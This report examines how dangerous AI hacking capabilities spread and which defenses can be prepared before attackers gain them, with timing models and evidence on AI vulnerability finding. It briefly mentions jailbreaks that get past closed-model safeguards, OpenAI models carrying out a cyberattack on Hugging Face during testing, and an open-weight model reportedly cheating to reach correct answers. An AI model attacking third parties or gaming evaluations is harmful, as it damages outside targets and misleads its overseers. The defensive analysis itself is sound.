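# Defenses that can be prepared before a dangerous AI capability spreads, and defenses that cannot

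## What are defenders preparing for, and how long do they have?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that would let a user, or the system itself, cause serious harm. The usual examples are breaking into computer networks and helping people without expert training make biological weapons. Such a capability tends to appear first in a few models that their developers control closely, then reach the general public months or years later. Researchers call this spread "diffusion."

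Defenders such as software companies, hospitals, power utilities and public health agencies can use the time before a dangerous AI capability spreads to prepare. Some preparations require the capability itself, as when a company runs an AI model over its own code to find the flaws that an attacker's model would find. Other measures, such as keeping backups offline, require no AI and could have started years ago.

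How a developer releases a model largely determines how fast its capabilities spread. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because many open-weight releases leave out the training data or part of the code. The weights alone are enough for misuse, though. Anyone who has them can cheaply train the model a little further to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

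### Why a capability gets cheaper after it appears

Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year, even though each new record-holding model costs more to train than the last. In a 2023 paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown attributed the falling cost to more efficient training algorithms and better hardware, and they expected both trends to continue. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to another estimate cited in the paper, 29 organizations had trained 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

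Using a model also gets cheaper, because smaller models, which run on cheaper machines, are becoming more capable. In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri (2026) compared scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35 percent on six standard tests had shrunk about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing needed for several harmful campaigns, including phishing, voice-cloning fraud and disinformation. He concluded that ten older data-center chips, on sale on eBay for a few thousand dollars, would be more than enough for any of them. The estimate covers only computing. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size (under 30 billion parameters) can complete such a campaign, and that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

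*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes rules that target the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, from rules that target a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Controlling the frontier stays manageable because only a few companies can afford the computing clusters it requires. Controlling a fixed capability gets harder every year because the computing power it requires keeps falling. Export controls may limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, but they do nothing to stop someone from running eight in a basement. Toner compares the problem to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

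Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a novice needs only a model that is good enough, whether or not better ones exist. Some people respond to Toner that the frontier still matters, since defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. She agrees that this can work in some cases and treats it as one part of a wider effort.

### From a capability to a harm

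Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new capability to real damage into five steps. Someone develops the capability (development), and it becomes available to various users (diffusion). Someone then uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). The user achieves their first aim, or an accident happens (initial harm), and further damage follows (impact).

Their running example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. A criminal uses a new general-purpose model to write such messages automatically to a company's staff, hoping to reach sensitive information on its systems. Sending the messages is the use. The initial harm occurs if a message works and the criminal gets the information. The impact comes later. For example, if the company makes arms, the criminal might sell its documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns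 how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

Society can intervene before the first two steps by persuading or forcing developers not to build a capability, or to release it slowly and with safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues call everything after that point adaptation, meaning changes that reduce the harm while taking the capability's existence and spread as given. They compare this division to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. There are three kinds of adaptation, one for each remaining step.

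Avoidance measures act before the use and make it harder or less worthwhile to attempt. The company in the example could make it difficult for the criminal to find the names and contact details of its staff. Governments could prosecute phishing often enough that the threat of punishment is credible. Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance because the threat of it deters criminals beforehand, even though the penalty comes after the crime.

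Protection measures keep an attempt from succeeding once it is made. Bernardi and colleagues call them "defence", but that word ordinarily covers all three kinds of measure, so "protection" is less confusing. The company could train its staff to recognize phishing, install software that warns them about suspicious messages, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. The software has to recognize fraudulent messages, which gets harder as models write better ones, but the approval rule still applies even after a perfect forgery has fooled one employee.

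Remedy measures reduce the damage after the initial harm has occurred. The company could have placed false documents among the real ones, so that the foreign buyer could not trust what it bought. Governments could discourage people with unwritten know-how from working for the buyer, which often needs that knowledge to make sense of the documents. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer retelling of the framework, uses the example of a financial scam, where better spam filters are the protection and insurance for victims is the remedy. Most remedies need early preparation even though they take effect late. Decoy documents, for example, must be in the files before a thief copies them.

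How a measure is classified depends on which event counts as the initial harm. In the financial version, that event is the theft of someone's login details, so a rule that limits what a single stolen login can open acts after the initial harm and counts as a remedy. The same rule was protection in the arms manufacturer's case. Bernardi and colleagues advise choosing the harm of interest first and arranging the other steps around it. When they apply the framework to larger threats, such as attacks on infrastructure, they offer the measures as brainstorming aids and do not claim that any particular one works.

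### The adaptation buffer and the head start

Defenders have two periods in which to prepare, and they begin at different times. Toner calls the longer one the adaptation buffer. She first describes it as the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones. Later in the same essay she starts it earlier, at a "clear forecast of capability". This definition is better because a hospital that knows what is coming can begin preparing before anyone has built the capability. The buffer ends when the capability is widely available. Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Defenders could start stockpiling protective equipment then.

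Defenders' head start is the time between when they get access to a capability and when attackers do. It cannot begin until someone gives defenders a working model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to a small consortium of organizations under the name Project Glasswing. The head start can also end early for some attackers. If a government steals the model, defenders lose their head start against that government but keep it against ordinary criminals who still lack access.

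The quality of the forecast determines how much longer the buffer is than the head start, and recent forecasts of hacking ability have been poor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the revised trend.

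In December, a capability again arrived sooner than expected. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than intended, so the result does not show that they could break into any well-run organization. But when a specialist agency misjudges the timing of a capability,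 as AISI did here, defenders lose the early part of the buffer and start work only when the first capable model appears.

Toner favors two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is better forecasting, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The other is a limited delay before wide release. She opposes any attempt to hold a capability back permanently.

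### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual sign that a capability has become widely available is its appearance in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organization Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag for AI capabilities in general at about four months.

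For hacking, the most detailed measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, which put two Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives the network comparison less weight because it has few such networks. It also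 made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

A newer estimate points to the upper end of that range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai added a little to the delay by holding back the weights for two weeks after announcing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so that it could test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

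These averages may not hold after a sudden jump. AISI counts the advance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest it has seen, and warns that its lag figures do not predict when open-weight models will repeat it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step network takeover. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. If open-weight models kept to a lag of four to seven months, one should have matched the April models between August and November 2026.

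Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos depends on the task. The claim is strongest for finding flaws, and people made it early. Cam Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, wrote in July that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, based partly on a test by the security company Semgrep. The test covered only one type of flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a requested record. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, against 37 percent for the best Claude model in the comparison, Opus 4.6, not Mythos. Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that Mythos stood out for turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, rather than for detection, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

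Other detection tests have a similar gap. The Decoder reported that the security company AISLE gave eight models, including a small open-weight one, the flawed code Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, and all eight spotted the flaw. But AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code, which is much of the work. In November, two open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so Mythos was again absent.

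Open-weight models did less well at writing attacks. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published their results for Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) described this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

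The closest result so far came in November, when the evaluation company Vals built two simulated company networks for AI models to break into. Wired reported the test, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* retold it. An open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives, against about 81 percent for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to pass from one company into another, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved 27. Two networks are a small sample, and the reported results do not include Mythos Preview. But GPT-6 Sol Daybreak is newer than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model that scores this close to it may well be around Mythos Preview's level at such break-ins. Open-weight models have probably also caught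 up at recognizing a flaw when someone points them at the right code. They were still well behind at turning flaws into working attacks in the July assessment, and none of these later tests reverses that result.

### Why the lag is only a rough clock

Defenders have less time than the open-weight lag, because attackers don't have to wait until they can download a capability. They can get it sooner in other ways, such as through a rival closed model. GPT-5.5 finished one of AISI's simulated networks soon after Mythos Preview did, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic has said it expects many other companies to build models of this class within six to twelve months. Each company decides separately whom to serve and what to block, so an attacker needs access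 only to the most permissive company's model.

Capabilities also spread from closed models. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has its capabilities immediately. Distillation, which trains a new model on a better model's answers, is slower but doesn't require a break-in. A White House memorandum of April 2026 complained of unauthorized distillation by foreign developers, though it maintained that the copies were not as good as the originals. Noah Lebovic (2026) disputes that last point in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

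An attacker may not need a model's weights. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a closed model's safeguards, and it makes the model about as useful to whoever finds it as an unguarded copy. But the developer can still notice the jailbreak and block it.

Models already on people's computers can become more dangerous without a new release. Toner lists this as one way the buffer could turn out too short. Dennison said the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around the model, which selects the code and directs the model to the parts worth attacking, rather than from the choice of model. Using more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on each attempt also helps. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. At list prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude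 Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

A laboratory's own systems can also cause harm before a capability spreads. In July 2026, OpenAI said that during testing, two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). The open-weight lag gives such a target no time to prepare, so only defenses that are already running can protect it.

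## When does a defense need the capability it guards against?

Defenders can have a defense in place before a dangerous capability appears only if they can build the defense without that capability. Toner writes that preparation can be much broader than "using good AI to defeat bad AI", since many useful measures need not involve AI.

### Design, testing, operation and updates

A defense may need the capability it guards against at any of four stages: design, testing, operation and updating. Some defenses can be designed without it. A company can plan a system of offline backups without having seen an AI model that breaks into networks. Testing without the capability is often harder. A firm that sells software for detecting cloned voices cannot know how well the software works until someone produces clones as good as the ones criminals will use. Other defenses need the capability whenever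 they operate, as when a company uses a model to search its own code for flaws. Some need it for updates. A spam filter can run on old software for years, but its makers need messages written by the newest models to keep the filter effective against such messages.

A capability-dependent defense fails without the capability at one or more of these stages, while a capability-independent defense does not need it at any of them. A mixed defense has some parts that need the capability and others that are worth having without it. Training staff to resist phishing is a mixed defense. A company needs a capable model to show staff the most convincing fakes, but without one it can still teach them a useful habit, which is to confirm any unusual payment by calling a number they already have.

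A defense can depend on the capability even if the organization it protects never has the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI developers can favor defenders when deciding who gets access to hacking capabilities, describes such an arrangement for the most dangerous systems. The operator, perhaps a government, lets almost nobody else use the system but runs simulated attacks on other organizations' networks for them. A hospital could learn its weaknesses this way without using the model itself. Its defense would still depend on the capability, because the tests could not begin until someone on the defenders' side had the system.

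A defense can also use AI without needing the dangerous capability. A model can predict how many beds a hospital will need in an outbreak without being able to work out how to make a virus more contagious. Defensive and dangerous capabilities are harder to separate in software, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same work as finding one to exploit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that tools for finding software flaws may help attackers too.

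Defenses that don't depend on the capability they guard against sometimes still have to wait for a forecast or for data on past losses. Puri suggests that officials identify and safeguard the raw materials and datasets that AI-enabled attacks would require, which they cannot do until they have some idea of what the attacks will look like. An insurer has to estimate how often attacks succeed and what they cost before it can set a price, and nobody can collect those figures for a new kind of attack until attackers start using it. Insurance can therefore arrive later than a defense that depends on the capability, though an insurer can start sooner if losses from older kinds of attack are a good enough guide.

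### Dependent and independent defenses of every kind

The table applies the test to twelve defenses. Most come from suggestions by Bernardi and colleagues, Toner, Puri, and Bengio and colleagues, but the ratings are this report's own judgments, based on the definitions above.

| Defense | Kind | Stage that needs the capability | Also waits for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts | Avoidance | Testing, updates | Nothing | Dependent |
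| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Avoidance | Testing and updates, for AI-redesigned sequences only | Nothing | Mixed |
| Safeguards around datasets and materials that attackers need | Avoidance | None | A forecast | Independent |
| Criminal penalties for election interference | Avoidance | None | Nothing | Independent |
| AI search for software flaws, followed by patching | Protection | Operation | Nothing | Dependent |
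| Staff training against phishing | Protection | Testing and updates, for the sample messages only | Nothing | Mixed |
| A second person's approval for opening sensitive files | Protection | None | Nothing | Independent |
| Rewriting software in a safer programming language | Protection | None | Nothing | Independent |
| AI search of a breached network for other ways in, before it goes back online | Remedy | Operation | Nothing | Dependent |
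| Drills for restoring a power grid after an AI-run attack | Remedy | Testing, for drills with a real AI attacker only | A forecast | Mixed |
| Offline backups | Remedy | None | Nothing | Independent |
| Insurance against cyberattacks | Remedy | None | Data on past losses | Independent |

Avoidance, protection and remedy each include dependent, mixed and independent defenses. The first three terms describe when a defense acts during an attack, whereas dependence concerns what defenders need while preparing it, possibly years earlier. A government that put off all its remedies until the capability arrived would needlessly delay backups, which can be prepared without it.

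A defense that needs the capability it guards against can often be replaced with one that doesn't. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms require proof that a new user is human. A platform that uses puzzles has to keep testing them against the best available models, since a puzzle that a model can solve no longer keeps bots out. Checking passports in person would avoid this problem, but users would give up more privacy, and some have no passport.

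Bengio and colleagues sort defenses differently, into measures that resist a shock, absorb it, help society recover from it, or make society less vulnerable to the next one. These categories also mix defenses that need the capability they guard against with defenses that don't. Their examples of absorbing a shock include software that detects AI-generated media as it spreads, which its makers have to test against the latest generators, and dividing a computer network into segments to contain an infection, which requires no AI.

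The test shows only when defenders can start preparing a defense, so one that passes may still be useless. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against harms from AI.

### Whether a defense is ready in time

Building time is the time it takes to produce a working defense, for instance by finding flaws and writing fixes. It includes raising the money, which Puri lists among the things that have to come before resilience efforts can grow. Roll-out time is the time it takes to get the defense to the people and machines it should protect. A capability-dependent defense is ready in time only if:

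*defenders' access date + building time + roll-out time < attackers' access date*

In other words, building and roll-out together must take less time than the defenders' head start. A capability-independent defense faces the same deadline but can start earlier:

*start date + building time + roll-out time < attackers' access date*

Defenders can start on the day a clear forecast appears, which gives them the whole adaptation buffer, or earlier. Özcan and colleagues argue for using this time now, while the threats from open-weight models are still fairly limited. A mixed defense needs a separate calculation for each part.

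Deploying a fix can take longer than the whole head start. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) cites an average of 471 days, or about 15 months, for hospital systems. Each patch needs heavy testing, and staff have to resolve conflicts with the other software it relies on. A hospital that took the average time would still be unpatched when a six-month head start ended, even if the fix had been ready on the first day. Guo and colleagues expect AI to speed up this work, for example by writing tests and spotting conflicts, but they found no research on using it to deploy security fixes.

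Some of the work on a dependent defense can be done before the access date, so only the rest uses up the head start. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread. A hospital could automate its testing of patches before any such tool exists.

A developer's release decisions can shorten or eliminate defenders' head start. *Asymmetry by Design* describes an "offensive overhang" that can develop when a developer refuses a capability to defenders as well as attackers. Attackers may then get it by another route while defenders are still waiting. Releasing the weights to everyone at once gives defenders no head start unless they had earlier access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open release also helps defenders, who can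 build local tools and respond faster. But it concludes that overall risk falls only if defenders adapt faster than open-weight models improve and faster than attackers gain access to them.

### A worked example

Suppose a clear forecast of a hacking capability appears in month 0. Defenders get a model with the capability in month 30 and attackers get one in month 36, so the head start is six months and the adaptation buffer is three years. These numbers are invented, as are the working times that follow, except the hospitals' roll-out time.

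A software company is considering two defenses. It could use the new model to find flaws in its product and then send patches to its customers. Finding and fixing the flaws takes two months, and most customers install the patches within another three. Or it could rewrite the product in a programming language that rules out many common flaws. The rewrite takes three years, plus four months to move customers to the new version, but the company can do it without the model.

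| Defense | Start (month) | Building (months) | Roll-out (months) | Ready (month) | Compared with month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching for most customers | 30 | 2 | 3 | 35 | 1 month early |
| Patching for hospitals that take 471 days | 30 | 2 | 15 | 47 | 11 months late |
| Rewrite begun a year before the forecast | −12 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 8 months early |
| Rewrite begun at the forecast | 0 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 4 months late |
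| Rewrite begun when defenders get the model | 30 | 36 | 4 | 70 | 34 months late |

The patching campaign needs the capability but still finishes in time for most customers. The rewrite can be done without it, but will miss the deadline unless the company begins more than four months before the forecast. A late rewrite still has some value. If the company replaces the internet-facing code first and ships each part to customers as it is finished, attackers in month 36 will find the old flaws only in places that are harder to reach.

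A capability that arrives ahead of the forecast affects the two defenses differently. Suppose it comes a year early for everyone, reaching defenders in month 18 and attackers in month 24. Defenders still have a six-month head start, and most customers have their patches by month 23, a month before attackers get the capability. The rewrite begun at the forecast is still not ready until month 40, now 16 months late. Theft of the model has the opposite effect. If a thief took it in month 30, on the day defenders received it, no patching campaign could finish in time, but a rewrite begun a year before the forecast would already be complete.

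A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption on which much of computer security relies. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organizations must switch to encryption that resists such attacks before anyone builds one. They can switch without having a quantum computer, so this defense is capability-independent, but it may still be late. Cryptographers now face an earlier deadline than they had planned for. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had been drafting an article that recommended immediately replacing the key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key, but taking more time to adapt to the new methods' larger digital signatures. He now thinks the advice about signatures is wrong, because there is not enough time if the work has to finish by 2029 instead of 2035.

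The deadline is even earlier for secrets. Someone can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists, so data that must stay secret for ten years needs the new encryption ten years before that computer exists. Mosca pointed out in 2015 that systems that keep long-term secrets should switch sooner than others. Valsorda now treats any key exchange that uses the old methods as a possible compromise, because it is very hard to be sure that nothing sent will still need to be secret in three years.

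### Cases that are hard to classify

Sometimes a weaker AI model is enough for the defense. Guo and colleagues describe a company that answers phone fraudsters with a chatbot that speaks in a grandmother's voice and wastes their time. The chatbot only has to keep the fraudsters on the line, so it doesn't have to be as good as any AI they use. To classify this defense, defenders have to define the dangerous capability as a fixed level of ability, such as imitating a person's voice well enough to fool their relatives. The chatbot can work below that level, so it is independent of the capability, and the company could start with a model it already had. But if fraudsters begin using models that recognize the chatbot, its makers may need equally good models to find out what gives it away and update it.

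Other defenses are possible without the capability but take much less work with it. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but Guo and colleagues report that the proof took tens of person-years and that software updates require engineers to rewrite proofs. AI can do part of this. In a system called Loopy, a language model proposes statements that should stay true each time a program repeats a loop, and a separate program, a solver, checks them. The solver can reject false statements, so a weak model mainly wastes time. According to Bengio and colleagues, the American defense research agency DARPA funds a project to automate another laborious task, translating programs from the older language C into Rust, which would remove a common class of memory errors.

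Strictly speaking, verification and rewriting are independent, since engineers can do both without AI. But a small company that cannot afford tens of person-years may have to wait. A company that can afford to start by hand usually should. In the worked example, suppose the model that defenders receive in month 30 makes the remaining work on the rewrite four times as fast. If the company waits for the model, the three years of work take nine months, and after four months of roll-out the new version is ready in month 43, seven months late. If it starts by hand at the forecast, only six months of work remain when the model arrives. The model cuts that to a month and a half, and after the same roll-out the new version is ready half a month before attackers get the capability. Waiting would succeed only if the model made the work more than 18 times as fast, and the company cannot know that in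 advance.

Some defenses become less effective as attackers improve. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that existing safeguards against AI-run cyberattacks rely on assumptions about attackers' abilities that become less reliable as AI agents improve and spread. It therefore recommends that defenders have AI agents that can attack. But the safeguards it criticizes are mostly restrictions on AI systems themselves, such as limits on training data, outputs and access. The argument is convincing for those restrictions but does not apply to every defense, since a model that writes better phishing messages does not make an offline backup easier to erase.

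A defense that wears out is dependent on the capability it guards against if renewing it requires that capability. Guo and colleagues expect an arms race between attackers and defenders who use the same AI technology. They found that most papers on AI-powered defenses against deepfakes dealt with traditional attacks instead of the new ones that advanced AI makes possible. The makers of a deepfake detector need fakes from the latest generators to keep it up to date, so it is dependent even if they built the first version without them. By contrast, a bank can respond to more convincing fraud by lowering the amount customers may transfer without a second approval, which requires no AI.

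A defense that needs regular renewal has to meet the timing condition at every renewal. Suppose a better deepfake generator comes out every four months, and the makers of a detector need two months to retrain it and send out the update. If they get each generator on the same day as everyone else, their detector is out of date half the time. With slightly more than two months of early access, they could have each update in place before the new fakes appeared.

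## Must AI vulnerability finders exist before defenders can patch ahead of attackers?

Searching software with AI and patching the flaws it finds is a capability-dependent defense, because it requires a model that can do the search. It is less clear how capable that model has to be. If it must match the attackers' model, defenders can't start until they get one that does, which is when their head start begins. But defenders could have started years ago if older tools find most of the same flaws.

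### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner does not allow, such as reading private files or crashing the machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that the software's developers did not previously know about. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability.

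Whoever finds a suspected flaw has to confirm that it is real, then usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), a human researcher generally reviews each report before it goes out. Maintainers normally get up to 90 days before Anthropic shares the details publicly, but only about a week if attackers are already using a critical flaw. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

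Many companies run old versions of a program that the newest patch does not fit, so someone has to rewrite the patch for each version. This work is known as backporting, and IBM and Red Hat sell it as a service called Lightwell. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities*, the two companies have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, and a Red Hat vice president said that finding them was only part of the work. The companies did not name the libraries or rate the severity of the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fixes matter.

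### Flaws that experts and older tools missed

Defenders can't patch a flaw until someone finds it, and some flaws stayed hidden for decades in code that experts had checked repeatedly. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines over the internet. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. Developers had long tested FFmpeg by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without a crash, because it fails only on a very unusual video frame.

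The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Many companies that rely on OpenBSD could have afforded $20,000 in any of those 27 years, but they had no tool that could recognize the flaw.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* adds an economic argument. Skilled attackers used to focus on valuable targets or widely used software because each new exploit took so much work. AI agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure, poorly maintained programs too, since a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Defenders cannot pay people to audit all of those programs, so they will need agents as well. The paper also recommends that defenders' agents write exploits to predict which flaws attackers will use.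 Those predictions would help maintainers decide what to fix first, but maintainers can fix a flaw without an exploit for it.

Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and Anthropic's models became good at finding them first. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model before Mythos Preview, reported 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. But it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview later did so 181 times with the same flaws. Mozilla had patched all of those flaws in the next version of the browser, so in this case a model that could rarely exploit them was enough to get them fixed.

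### What weaker models can find

Stanislav Fort ran several tests for AISLE, including one in which all eight models spotted a flaw that Mythos Preview is credited with finding. The results depend heavily on how much he told the models in advance.

| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD (Carlini and colleagues) | The whole project, one file to focus on and a request to find a vulnerability | Found the flaw in a search of 1,000 runs |
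| Eight cheap models on a FreeBSD flaw | The faulty function, an explanation of its role and a note that one value came from the network | All eight found the flaw |
| The same eight models on the OpenBSD flaw | The relevant piece of code | One worked out the whole flaw |
| Six of them on the repaired FreeBSD function | The repaired function, three times each | One recognized it as safe every time |

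The last test casts doubt on the result of the second. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, after a reader raised the problem, that three of the six models claimed to see a vulnerability in the repaired function every time. Their success with the faulty version is therefore weak evidence that they can tell vulnerable code from safe code. Maintainers who received such reports would spend their time on false alarms.

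*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that people cited Fort's tests as evidence for more than he had claimed. The tests do not show that someone could point a cheap model at a large codebase, ask for security problems and get the same flaws. Fort agrees, and argues that the software around the model should choose the code and filter out false alarms. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scanner built on this idea. AISLE tried it with six models on faulty and repaired code and judged the small open-weight models surprisingly good, but this first trial used flaws AISLE already knew about.

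Searches for unknown flaws are better evidence. AISLE has run its own system since mid-2025 with models from several companies, and says outsiders have validated more than 180 of the flaws it found in over 30 projects. These include all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in one release of OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites use. AISLE competes with Anthropic in this work, so it has a commercial reason to play down Anthropic's model, but its list of confirmed flaws does not depend on its view of that model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) also reports finding new zero-days with a specialized workflow that ran on Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1.

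Defenders therefore need a capable finder, but one weaker than the attackers' best model can still be very useful. A stronger model probably matters most for flaws like the one in OpenBSD, which only one of Fort's eight models worked out in full, though all eight were given the right code.

### A contest to build the defense early

DARPA and ARPA-H ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to try to have automated repair ready before AI hacking became common. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where each team's system had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organizers had put 63 flaws into the programs, most of them newly written so that models could not reproduce the answers from training. A patch earned up to six points, while demonstrating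 a flaw earned at most two.

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and patched 11 of them. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

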